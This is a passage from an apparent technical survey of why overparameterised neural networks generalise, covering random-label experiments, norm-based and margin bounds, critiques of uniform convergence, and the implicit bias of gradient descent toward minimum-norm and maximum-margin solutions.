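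1. Choose $a$ so that $t_i=\langle a,x_i\rangle$, the position of point $x_i$ along a line, is different for each point, and number the points from left to right.
2. Place one threshold just before each point, so that $b_1<t_1<b_2<t_2<\dots<b_n<t_n$. Hidden unit $j$ then outputs zero for every point before the $j$-th.
3. Choose the output weights in order. The first point activates only the first unit, so its target fixes $w_1$. The second point activates two units, and since $w_1$ is already known, its target fixes $w_2$. The same step works for every later point.

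For example, suppose three points fall at positions 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the targets are 1, 0 and 1. The first point requires $0.5w_1=1$, so $w_1=2$. The second requires $1.5\cdot 2+0.5w_2=0$, so $w_2=-6$. The third requires $2.5\cdot 2-1.5\cdot 6+0.5w_3=1$, so $w_3=10$.

For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 2,352 colour values each as in the experiments, this construction needs 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of Inception's total. The count is low because all the hidden units share the vector $a$, whereas an ordinary fully connected network of the same width would have separate input weights for each unit. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but not that SGD would find them, so it supports the experiments but does not replace them.

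### What the experiments rule out

The runs with true and random labels used the same network, training procedure and number of examples, so any upper bound on the gap that depends only on these must be the same for both. Inception's gap was about 90 points with random labels, so the bound must be at least that large for true labels too, where the measured gap was 14. Restricting the bound to functions that SGD can reach does not make it smaller, because SGD reached the functions that fit random labels.

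VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability all fail in this way:

- Networks that easily fit 50,000 random labels probably have a VC dimension of at least that order, far above the limit of about 220 for a useful VC bound.
- The experiment was almost a direct measurement of Rademacher complexity, except that it used ten classes of random labels and not two. Zhang and colleagues expected the same outcome with two, which would put the complexity close to its maximum of 1.
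- The uniform stability constant $\beta$ is the same whatever the labels are. Since the expected gap is at most $2\beta$, a gap of 0.9 on random labels means that $\beta$ is at least 0.45, when a useful bound needs about $1/n$, or 0.00002.

In *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) describe the problem of generalisation as what we can infer about test performance from training performance, and say the answer could be "nothing at all".

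The classical theorems remain true, but Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that these theorems allow a complex hypothesis class to do well on the distributions that suit it.

The experiments also do not rule out guarantees that depend on the labels or the trained network. A network that fits random labels might need larger weights, have smaller margins or be harder to compress than one that fits true labels, and a bound based on such a difference could be small for true labels and large for random ones. The experiments also leave room for weaker forms of stability that depend on the data, although Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have found these difficult to use. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) turned the experiment into a general test, under which a measure that has the same value on natural and randomised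 data cannot explain generalisation.

### Patterns before noise

A network that can memorise noise may still learn real data differently. Arpit and colleagues looked for such differences by training fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across the whole image) on CIFAR-10, with varying amounts of noise in the images or labels.

In one experiment, a network was trained on MNIST for a single epoch from 100 different random starts, and its misclassification rate was recorded for each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time. This suggests that the easy examples follow patterns that the network learns early. When noise replaced the images, the misclassification rates varied between examples by no more than chance would produce.

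They then randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the wrong labels. The networks learned general patterns first and memorised the exceptions later. Zhang and colleagues had found no benefit from early stopping on CIFAR-10 with its original labels, which contain far less noise.

Arpit and colleagues also tracked the complexity of the learned function. They estimated the share of validation images whose predicted class could be flipped by changing each pixel value by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 255. A high share means many images lie close to a class boundary. This share rose sharply when the networks went from fitting real patterns to fitting noise.

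Dropout, an explicit regulariser, reduced the fit to random labels with little loss of validation accuracy on real labels, particularly when combined with training on deliberately altered images. This qualifies the conclusion of Zhang and colleagues, because a regulariser that cannot prevent memorisation may still slow it down.

The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) attributes the order of learning to the way SGD combines gradients. Examples that share a pattern push the weights in the same direction, while the pushes from wrongly labelled examples largely cancel out at first. Theorists understand the order better in networks with only linear layers. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes that gradient descent on these networks learns the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first, so it fits noise late.

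The order of learning explains why a network can generalise well partway through training. It does not by itself explain why, in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with partially corrupted labels, networks that had fitted every wrong label still did better than chance on test data.

### What random labels teach a network

Training on random labels also teaches a network something about the images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels. Training tends to enlarge the weights, which can itself speed up later learning, so they rescaled the weights to their original size before continuing training on 25,000 different images with either real or new random labels. In some settings, the pre-trained network learned the new data faster than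 one starting from scratch, with either kind of label.

Maennel and colleagues traced much of the benefit to the first layer. The principal components of the data are the directions in which image patches vary, ordered by the amount of variation. They proved for normally distributed inputs that, on average, training on random labels aligns the principal components of the first-layer weights with those of the data. The proof relies on symmetry. Neither the random labels nor the random starting weights have a preferred direction, so any preferred direction in the trained weights must come from the inputs.

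In a small convolutional network, randomly drawing new first-layer filters with the same covariance as the trained ones recovered almost all of the speed-up. A three-layer version, with filters computed from the images alone, raised test accuracy after 100 training steps from 31% to 40%. After 1,000 steps the advantage was smaller, 56% compared with 53%.

Pre-training on random labels could also slow later training, as it did when the same VGG16 experiment used a different scale of initial weights and a different number of random classes. Final test accuracy on real labels was lower in both settings. The later layers had become specialised, and many of their units stopped responding when the data changed. Wider layers reduced the problem.

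### Do other models behave the same way?

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, replied that nothing about fitting random labels is special to neural networks. They repeated the experiment with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. A kernel sets how strongly the outputs for two inputs are correlated. They used

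$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is a length scale, so similar images tend to get similar outputs. This distribution gives some probability to functions that fit any labels, but much more to smooth ones.

The Gaussian process reached 100% training accuracy and 10.4% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels. With true labels it reached 72.8% in training and 54.3% in testing. This only partly replicates the result of Zhang and colleagues, whose networks also fitted the true labels almost perfectly. However, Zhang and colleagues had reached 54% test accuracy with a kernel method that fits the true labels exactly. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) found in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* that kernel methods with a perfect or near-perfect fit predict well on six real-world datasets, and that some kernels easily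 fit random labels.

Wilson and Izmailov separate two properties that capacity measures run together: which functions a model can represent, and how probable it makes each of them before seeing data. The second property gives the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels $y$ averaged over all functions $f$ that the model allows:

$$p(y)=\int p(y\mid f)\,p(f)\,df$$

Their estimates of it fell as they corrupted more labels, both for a Gaussian process on two CIFAR-10 classes and for a neural network on all ten. Unlike VC dimension, it therefore differs between true and random labels.

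Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the simpler example of a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. It fits a straight line to points that lie on one, but it can also pass through points that are pure noise. Wilson concludes that deep learning never required rethinking generalisation, partly because older guarantees based on how far a trained network can be compressed already distinguish the two cases.

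These examples show that models able to fit noise can still generalise, whether or not they are neural networks. They do not explain why some models generalise much better than others. The Gaussian process, the fully connected networks and Inception can all fit random labels, yet their test accuracies on true labels range from about 50% to 86%.

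## 2017 to 2021: bounds from weight norms, and a case against uniform convergence

The random-label experiments did not rule out guarantees that depend on the trained weights. Bartlett's work in the 1990s had already suggested one, because a network with small weights and large margins belongs to a much smaller class than its number of parameters implies.

With several categories, the margin on an example is the network's output for the right category minus its largest output for any other. The margin is informative only relative to the size of the weights, because doubling every weight in a ten-layer ReLU network with no bias terms multiplies all the outputs, and so all the margins, by 1,024 without changing any prediction. As *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out, a bound that used the raw margin would therefore be invalid. The margin has to be divided by something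 that grows at the same rate.

### The spectrally normalised margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, found such a divisor. For a ReLU network with $K$ weight matrices $A_1,\dots,A_K$, they defined the spectral complexity

$$R=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{K}\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\lVert A_i^\top-M_i^\top\rVert_{2,1}^{2/3}}{\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma^{2/3}}\right)^{3/2}$$

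They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network and every margin $\gamma>0$ satisfy

$$L_D(f)\le \hat L_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\left(\frac{\lVert X\rVert\,R}{\gamma\,n}\ln h+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

Here $\hat L_\gamma$ is the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The other factors are:

- $\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma$, the spectral norm, is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. The product over all layers limits how far the output can move when the input moves by one unit.
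- $\lVert A_i^\top-M_i^\top\rVert_{2,1}$ measures how far a layer lies from a reference matrix $M_i$ chosen in advance. It takes the length of each unit's vector of incoming weights, after subtracting the reference, and adds up these lengths. Zero is a reasonable reference for a plain network. The identity matrix suits a residual network, where each layer makes a small change to its input.
- $\lVert X\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs. For inputs of similar length it grows like $\sqrt n$, so the whole term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ if the other factors stay fixed.
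- $h$ is the width of the widest layer and enters only through its logarithm.

If the references are zero, doubling every weight in the ten-layer network multiplies both $R$ and the margins by 1,024, so the bound does not change.

The proof avoids the redundancy of the plain union bound by building a finite list of networks such that every network in the class gives almost the same outputs on the training inputs as some network on the list. Each later layer multiplies a rounding error by at most that layer's spectral norm, so small norms allow coarse rounding and a short list. The logarithm of the list's length then replaces $\ln M$, and standard results on Rademacher complexity complete the proof.

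Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, using plain SGD without regularisation. The raw margins looked similar in the two cases, but after division by the spectral complexity, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. This measure therefore distinguishes the two cases, which VC dimension cannot do. During training, the product of spectral norms followed the gap closely until the gap levelled off. The product then kept growing, but dividing it by the margin removed that growth. Weight decay made no visible difference to the normalised margins, which fits its small effect on test error.

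The agreement is in the ordering, not in the size of the bound. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, computed spectral measures between $2.1\times10^{15}$ and $1.5\times10^{16}$ for fully connected networks with nine hidden layers trained on MNIST, while the measured gaps were about 2 points. They list these figures beside VC dimensions, which enter a bound after division by $n$ and a square root. Even the smallest spectral figure gives a bound of about 190,000 on the error rate when treated the same way.

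Much of the excess comes from multiplying worst cases. If each of ten matrices can stretch some vector tenfold, the product is $10^{10}$, even if no real image is stretched that much at every layer. Bartlett and colleagues asked whether an average over the data could replace the worst case. They also proved that the Rademacher complexity of the class of all ReLU networks with a given product of spectral norms grows at least in proportion to that product, so a much smaller bound needs a more restricted class.

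### Bounds that grow with the training set

A bound that is far too large can still help explain the generalisation gap if it rises and falls with the gap. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked whether the norm bounds shrink as the training set size $n$ grows. Even the old parameter-counting bounds shrink as $1/\sqrt n$.

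They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST subsets of different sizes, using SGD with one example per batch. Training stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, which makes runs of different sizes comparable. Test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$. The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$. Together, these outweigh the $\sqrt n$ in the bounds' denominators, so the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a closely related bound both grew as $n^{0.68}$. At those rates, each doubling of the training set cuts the test error by about 26% and raises the bounds by about 60%.

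Several simple repairs failed. Using the median margin instead of the margin that 99% of examples reach still gave bounds that grew like $n^{0.48}$. Measuring distance from the centre of the region that SGD explores did not help either, because two networks trained from the same starting weights on different samples also ended up further apart as $n$ grew. Belkin and colleagues had seen norms grow with $n$ in kernel methods and attributed the growth to label noise, but Nagarajan and Kolter saw it without adding label noise.

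The result depends on the training settings. With 32 examples per batch, the bounds did shrink, like $n^{-0.23}$, but test error fell faster, like $n^{-0.44}$. In a network with one very wide hidden layer, the bounds stayed almost constant. For a fixed training set, smaller batches slightly lowered test error but raised the bounds by a factor of about 100. These measurements show that particular bounds track the wrong quantity, but leave open whether a better choice of norm would work.

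### A typical data set on which the classifier fails

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a problem in which no choice of norm can help. Each input has two parts. The first part is $x_1=2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$, so it determines the label. The second part, $x_2$, is pure noise, with $D$ independent normal coordinates of variance $32/D$ each, where $D$ is much larger than $n$. The classifier is linear and starts from zero weights. One gradient step of size 1 per training example gives

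$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_2^{(i)}$$

The sign of $w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2$ is the prediction. Three calculations show how this classifier behaves:

- On a new example, the first part contributes $4y$. The noise in the new example is unrelated to $w_2$, so the second part contributes a random number with standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{n/D}$. If $D$ is a thousand times $n$, this is about 1, and the classifier is wrong roughly once in 25,000 examples.
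- On a training example, $w_2$ contains that example's own noise, which contributes about $32y$. The total is about $36y$, so the classifier fits the training set.
- Now reverse the sign of the noise in a training example and keep its label. The contribution of the second part becomes about $-32y$ and the total about $-28y$, so the prediction is wrong.

Let $S$ be the training set, $h_S$ the classifier learned from it, and $S'$ the same set with the noise in every example negated. The classifier $h_S$ misclassifies essentially every example in $S'$. But $S'$ is a typical data set, because Gaussian noise is as likely to take a value as its negative.

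A uniform convergence bound is two-sided if it limits the absolute difference between population risk and training loss. The tightest possible version covers only the classifiers that the algorithm actually learns from typical data sets. It still fails, as follows:

1. Whoever proves the bound chooses a collection of typical data sets with total probability at least $1-\delta$ and may ignore all others.
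2. Reversing the noise preserves probability. The data sets whose reversed versions lie outside the collection therefore have total probability at most $\delta$.
3. If $\delta\le 1/4$, at least half of the probability belongs to data sets $S$ for which both $S$ and $S'$ are in the collection. For nearly all of these, $h_S$ has a population error of at most some tiny $\varepsilon$ and is wrong on all of $S'$.
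4. Take one such $S$. The bound must cover $h_S$, because $S$ is in the collection, and must hold on $S'$ for the same reason. The difference there is $|\varepsilon-1|$, so the bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

Discarding bad classifiers does not help, since every remaining classifier can have an error below $\varepsilon$. Each classifier fails on a data set specific to it, which we have a negligible chance of drawing. But uniform convergence only lets us exclude the same data sets for all classifiers. The argument also covers two-sided bounds that vary by classifier.

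To see whether ordinary training behaves similarly, Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points, and test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, which again produces a set with the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified every point in this new set, even when the set had about 60,000 points. This result is experimental, not proved. They conjectured that SGD generally finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training points, which rarely affect new examples.

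Nagarajan and Kolter state two limits to their argument. It does not cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, and it applies only to two-sided bounds. However, they argue that existing techniques are all effectively two-sided, including PAC-Bayes bounds, which compare the trained solution with a prior fixed in advance.

### The label-noise argument

A second objection concerns data with wrong labels and does not require a constructed example. Suppose there are two classes and each label is flipped with probability $q<1/2$, in both the training set and the population. The irreducible error is then at least $q$. A network that fits the training set exactly therefore has a gap of at least $q$, and any valid bound on its gap must be at least $q$ too.

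*Fit without fear* (2021) uses this to argue against all guarantees in which training loss plus a capacity term limits the population risk. With a noise level of $q=0.4$, the bound has to be at least 0.4 to be true and below 0.5 to be better than guessing, so overstating the gap by a quarter would make it vacuous. The capacity term would need to reflect the noise level almost exactly, and it is hard to see how a general measure of capacity could do so. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) examined four earlier analyses of networks that fit their data exactly and found that each either excluded noisy labels or gave a vacuous bound once they were added.

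This argument is weak for nearly clean data such as MNIST, where the floor $q$ is close to zero. The construction with reversed noise applies there, since the labels in that construction are always correct. The label-noise argument also allows a bound slightly above $q$, so it sets a demanding standard but doesn't prove that no bound can meet it.

### Replies in defence of uniform convergence

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, proposed applying uniform convergence to a surrogate, a second predictor that resembles the trained one but ignores some of the detail in the training set. If $h$ is the trained predictor and $g$ the surrogate, the expected gap splits exactly into three terms:

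$$\mathbb E[L_D(h)-L_{\text{train}}(h)]=\mathbb E[L_D(h)-L_D(g)]+\mathbb E[L_D(g)-L_{\text{train}}(g)]+\mathbb E[L_{\text{train}}(g)-L_{\text{train}}(h)]$$

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle term, and other methods can handle the rest. In the linear example above, an obvious surrogate is the classifier with $w_2$ set to zero. It has few parameters and almost always makes the same predictions as the original.

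Their main example is linear regression with more features than examples, where $h$ is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest weights. They first confirmed the negative result for this case, showing that no class containing $h$ with probability above two thirds has a two-sided bound that falls to one and a half times the noise level, although a bound equal to the noise level is needed. For the surrogate they took the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. The third term is then the average squared noise in the training labels, so the surrogate's training loss includes the noise level and the capacity measure does not have to account for it. Under suitable conditions on the inputs, the other two terms vanish as the data grow.

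This answers the label-noise argument in principle, but computing the surrogate requires the true labels. The final guarantee also essentially matches one that other researchers had already proved directly. Negrea and colleagues describe their method as separating the part of the explanation that uniform convergence provides from the part it does not.

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, analysed the trained predictor itself but used a different kind of uniform convergence. In their regression problem, the label depends on a few signal features plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a huge number of weak "junk" features are unrelated to it. The minimum-norm solution uses the junk features to fit the noise. Its weights on them barely affect predictions on new data, so its population error approaches $\sigma^2$, the lowest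 possible.

Ordinary uniform convergence fails on this problem. Over all predictors whose norm is at most that of the minimum-norm solution, the largest two-sided gap grows without limit. Even if the class includes only typical outputs of the algorithm, the bound is still at least $3\sigma^2$. The proof reverses the signs of the junk features. In the simplest case, with no signal features, a predictor trained on the reversed data outputs $-y$ wherever the original label is $y$. Its average squared error on the original data is therefore $4\sigma^2$, while its population error is $\sigma^2$, a gap of $3\sigma^2$.

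Zhou and colleagues point out that this predictor has low population error and high training error, a failure of little concern. The usual argument for generalisation needs only a one-sided bound, on population risk minus training loss. No construction of this kind can exclude a one-sided bound, because whenever an algorithm generalises, such a bound holds for some class of its typical outputs. This is a weak defence by itself, since one could establish the bound by first proving that the algorithm generalises.

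Their positive result requires the bound to hold only for predictors that have small weights and also fit the training set exactly. The reversed data set then does not affect the bound, because the predictor does not fit it. They calculated the largest population error among such predictors as a function of norm, and at the minimum norm this error approaches $\sigma^2$. Both conditions are needed, because in this problem a predictor that meets only one can have a large error.

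Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the approach to exact fits in any class of linear predictors on normally distributed data. Their bound depends on the Gaussian width of the class, which measures how strongly its members can align with a random direction. The bound recovers the earlier result for the minimum-norm solution and gives a new one for the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

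These replies show that some arguments based on uniform convergence still work when two-sided bounds fail, even with noisy labels. Their main results are for linear regression, mostly with normally distributed inputs, and they provide no numerical guarantee for an image classifier.

### A separate bound for each trained network

Li and Xu returned to deep networks with a bound that depends on what the trained network does to the data. They begin with a prior, a probability distribution over networks fixed before training. The complexity of a trained network $f$ at precision $\varepsilon$ is

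$$\log\frac{1}{\pi(B(f,\varepsilon))}$$

where $\pi(B(f,\varepsilon))$ is the prior probability of all networks whose losses are within $\varepsilon$ of those of $f$, averaged over the training data and the population. A network with many near-equivalents has low complexity, however many parameters describe it. The gap is then at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ plus the square root of the complexity divided by $n$, along with a small term for the confidence level.

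Computing this probability directly is hopeless for a large network, so they derived an upper limit from the features, the outputs of each layer on the data. For fully connected networks it has roughly the form

$$L_D-L_{\text{train}}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^{K}(d_l+d_{l-1})\,r_l}$$

where $d_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$ and $r_l$ is the effective dimension of the features entering that layer, meaning the number of directions in which they vary appreciably. A layer between two sets of 4,096 units has about 16.8 million weights. If its input features vary in only 12 directions, its term in the sum is about 98,000. In the widest network that Li and Xu trained on MNIST, the features in the last five hidden layers had effective ranks between 12 and 15. The products of norms that inflate the spectral bound enter only through logarithms when the features are this compressed.

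The table gives some of their results for the MNIST networks. The first two hidden layers always had 2,048 units, and the other seven had the width shown. The last two columns are comparable, since both go under the square root after division by $n$.

| Width | Parameters | Measured gap (points) | VC dimension (estimate) | Li and Xu's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.0 million | 2.05 | $9.3\times10^{8}$ | $6.4\times10^{7}$ |
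| 512 | 8.4 million | 1.86 | $1.3\times10^{9}$ | $5.3\times10^{7}$ |
| 4,096 | 115 million | 2.10 | $2.1\times10^{10}$ | $4.8\times10^{7}$ |

Their measure falls as the networks grow, whereas the VC estimate rises more than twentyfold. For residual networks on CIFAR-10, the measure falls from 8.8 million with 20 layers to 2.6 million with 110, although it rises at 32 layers, and the generalisation gap shrinks from 7.5 to 5.8 points. On MNIST the gap shows no trend with width, so the falling measure does not explain the differences in the gap between those networks.

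The resulting guarantees are still vacuous. Before constants, the square root of the measure divided by the number of training examples is about 28 for the smallest MNIST value, with 60,000 examples, and about 7 for the best residual network. The measure also exceeds the number of parameters in every residual network and in all but the widest MNIST network. Li and Xu trained only on true labels, so their experiments do not test whether the measure rises when the labels are random.

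Li and Xu's unconditional theorem uses the features of the whole population, which nobody can observe. A second theorem uses only the training data, but it assumes that the directions in which the training features vary also capture nearly all the variation in new data, at the relevant precision. Li and Xu leave proving this as an open problem. Their calculations also replace a local measure of the network's sensitivity with a product of spectral norms, which is a valid upper bound only under conditions that they did not verify.

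Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that recent explanations call individual trained networks "simple" without a theorem linking that simplicity to good generalisation. Li and Xu prove such a link for fully connected networks, but their guarantee is too weak to explain the gaps they measured.

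## 2017 to 2021: what gradient descent prefers among solutions that fit

An overparameterised network usually has infinitely many weight settings that fit its training set exactly but give different predictions on new data. Norm bounds take the trained weights as given, so they do not explain why training ends at weights that generalise. In 2014, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro suggested that training favours small weights even when the loss contains no penalty on weight size, which is an example of implicit regularisation. Theorists then looked for the exact form of this preference, starting with linear models.

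### The linear case

Take a model that predicts $w\cdot x$, with more weights than training examples and no redundant examples. With half the squared error as the loss, one step of gradient descent is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-w_t\cdot x_i)\,x_i$$

Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they therefore always have the form $w=X^\top\alpha$, where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $\alpha$ holds one coefficient per example. An exact fit also satisfies $Xw=y$. Together, the two conditions give

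$$XX^\top\alpha=y$$

which has exactly one solution. Of all the exact fits, gradient descent can end only at this one. The same holds for SGD, because each of its steps also adds multiples of training inputs.

This is the minimum-norm solution. Let $w'$ be any other exact fit, and let $v=w'-w$. Since $Xw'=Xw$, the vector $v$ is perpendicular to every training input, and therefore to $w$, which is a linear combination of them. By Pythagoras' theorem, $\lVert w'\rVert^2=\lVert w\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2$, so $w'$ is longer.

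For example, suppose the only training point is $x=(1,2)$ with $y=5$. Any weights with $w_1+2w_2=5$ fit it, including $(5,0)$, $(3,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.1, the first prediction is 0 and the error is 5, so the first step moves the weights to $(0.5,1)$. The prediction is then 2.5, and the next step moves them to $(0.75,1.5)$. Every step halves the remaining error, and the weights move in a straight line towards $(1,2)$, which has a squared length of 5, compared with 25 for $(5,0)$.

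The result depends on the starting point and the algorithm. The weights $(4,-2)$ also predict 0 for this example, and gradient descent from there ends at $(5,0)$, because it always finds the exact fit closest to its start. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope at each step, goes from zero to $(0,2.5)$. Zhang and colleagues point out that a linear model's training loss has the same curvature at every exact fit, so the shape of the loss does not distinguish between these fits.

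### From a small norm to good predictions

The equation for $\alpha$ depends on the inputs only through dot products between pairs of examples. A kernel method replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity, which amounts to fitting a linear model on a different and often much larger set of features. Finding the minimum-norm fit still requires solving only one system of linear equations, with one unknown per training example. Zhang and colleagues solved this system for two image datasets, with no penalty on the weights. For MNIST, the matrix of similarities was 30 gigabytes, and a 24-core workstation solved the system in under three minutes.

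| Dataset | Features | Norm of the fit | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Unprocessed images | about 220 | 1.2 |
| MNIST | Gabor wavelets, which respond to edges | about 390 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian kernel on pixels | – | 46 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network with 32,000 random filters | – | 17 |

Adding a weight penalty did not help on MNIST and lowered the random-filter model's error on CIFAR-10 only from 17% to 15%.

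In the two MNIST rows, the solution with the larger norm had half the test error, which counts against the norm as an explanation. Gerbelot and colleagues give the capacity of linear predictors with norm at most $B$, on normalised data, as $B^2$, so increasing the norm from 220 to 390 would triple the capacity if the features were on the same scale. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the minimum norm is "not predictive of generalization performance" and is only a small part of the explanation.

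However, the two norms measure weights on different features, so they are not directly comparable. On a single set of features, the norm was more informative. For instance, it is easy to build a model that fits the training data exactly but does badly on the test images, by also training it to give wrong answers on those images. Zhang and colleagues note that such a fit has a much larger norm than the minimum.

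The example with $x=(1,2)$ and $y=5$ shows why the features matter. If the true rule is $y=x_1+2x_2$, the minimum-norm solution $(1,2)$ is right for every input. If the true rule is $y=5x_1$, the training example and the solution are the same, but the solution predicts 1 for the input $(1,0)$, where the right answer is 5.

Recording the first feature in units a tenth of the size changes the training input to $(10,2)$. The minimum-norm solution is then about $(0.48,0.10)$, or $(4.8,0.10)$ in the original units. It predicts 4.8 for the old input $(1,0)$, which is nearly right under the second rule but now badly wrong under the first.

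The effect is much larger with many features. Suppose there are 1,000 independent features with equal variance, 100 training examples without noise, and a label that depends on just one feature. The minimum-norm solution is the projection of the true weights onto the 100-dimensional subspace that the training inputs span. The projection keeps on average a tenth of the squared length of the true weights, so the error on new data is about 90% of the variance of the labels. If the relevant feature varied a hundred times as much as the others, the minimum-norm solution would predict almost perfectly.

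Gerbelot and colleagues state the no-free-lunch theorem. For any learning rule, there is a distribution on which some predictor makes no errors, yet the learning rule does little better than guessing if there are few training examples compared with the number of possible inputs. A preference for small norms can therefore explain a small generalisation gap only if the true rule also has a small norm in the features that the model uses.

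### Classification and the maximum margin

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-u})$, where $u=y\,(w\cdot x)$ is the margin and $y$ is +1 or −1. This loss is never zero. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent can always lower the loss by enlarging the weights, so their norm grows without limit and no minimum-norm solution exists. The predicted classes depend only on the direction of the weights.

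Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found that direction. They proved that the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t)=\hat w\ln t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2\ \text{ such that } y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for all } i$$

where $\rho(t)$ grows at most like $\ln\ln t$. The direction of $\hat w$ is the one with the largest margin for a given norm, which is also the solution that a support vector machine finds. The theorem requires that a linear classifier can separate the training data, that the learning rate is small enough, and that the loss is smooth and has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does. Unlike the squared-loss result, it holds for any starting point.

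The exponential tail of the loss causes the preference. Each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-u}$, where $u$ is its margin, so an example with margin 10 counts about 7 times as much as one with margin 12. When the weights have doubled, the margins are 20 and 24, and the ratio is about 55. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins affect the direction of the weights, and gradient descent keeps increasing those margins.

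The convergence is very slow. The distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks like $1/\ln t$, while the training loss shrinks like $1/t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about 1,000 but only halves the distance. The margin can therefore keep improving long after the training error reaches zero.

The theorem also predicts that validation loss eventually rises like $\ln t$ if the maximum-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong, because the growing weights increase the model's confidence in the wrong label. Soudry and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

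| Epoch | Training loss | Training error (%) | Validation loss | Validation error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.52 | 12.4 |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 9.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0 | 1.01 | 8.92 |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0 | 1.18 | 8.9 |

Validation loss more than doubled while validation error fell, so stopping at the lowest validation loss would have produced a worse classifier. But most of the fall in validation error happened while the network was still learning to fit the training images. After epoch 400 the error fell by only 0.2 points, so any further growth in the margin made little difference to accuracy. The theorem also applies to a deep ReLU network only if a single layer is trained and, after some point, no unit switches between active and inactive.

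The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains how the result connects to generalisation. When the inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, infinitely many directions separate the training data, and some generalise badly. Gradient descent converges to the one with the largest margin, and standard margin bounds guarantee a small gap for classifiers with large margins. This argument works only if the data allow a large margin. With that many dimensions, a linear classifier can usually separate random labels too, and gradient descent then finds the maximum-margin classifier even though the labels carry no information.

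Changing the optimiser can change the solution. In a two-feature example, momentum (which carries over part of each earlier step) did not change the final direction. Adam, which scales each weight's step according to its recent gradients, also reached zero training error but had not converged to the maximum-margin direction after two million epochs.

### Margins in deep networks

In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) extended the result to networks in which every layer is trained. A network is homogeneous of order $K$ if multiplying all its weights $\theta$ by $c>0$ multiplies its output by $c^K$. A $K$-layer ReLU network without bias terms has this property. Lyu and Li define the normalised margin as the smallest margin on the training set divided by $\lVert\theta\rVert^K$, so multiplying all the weights by $c$ leaves it unchanged.

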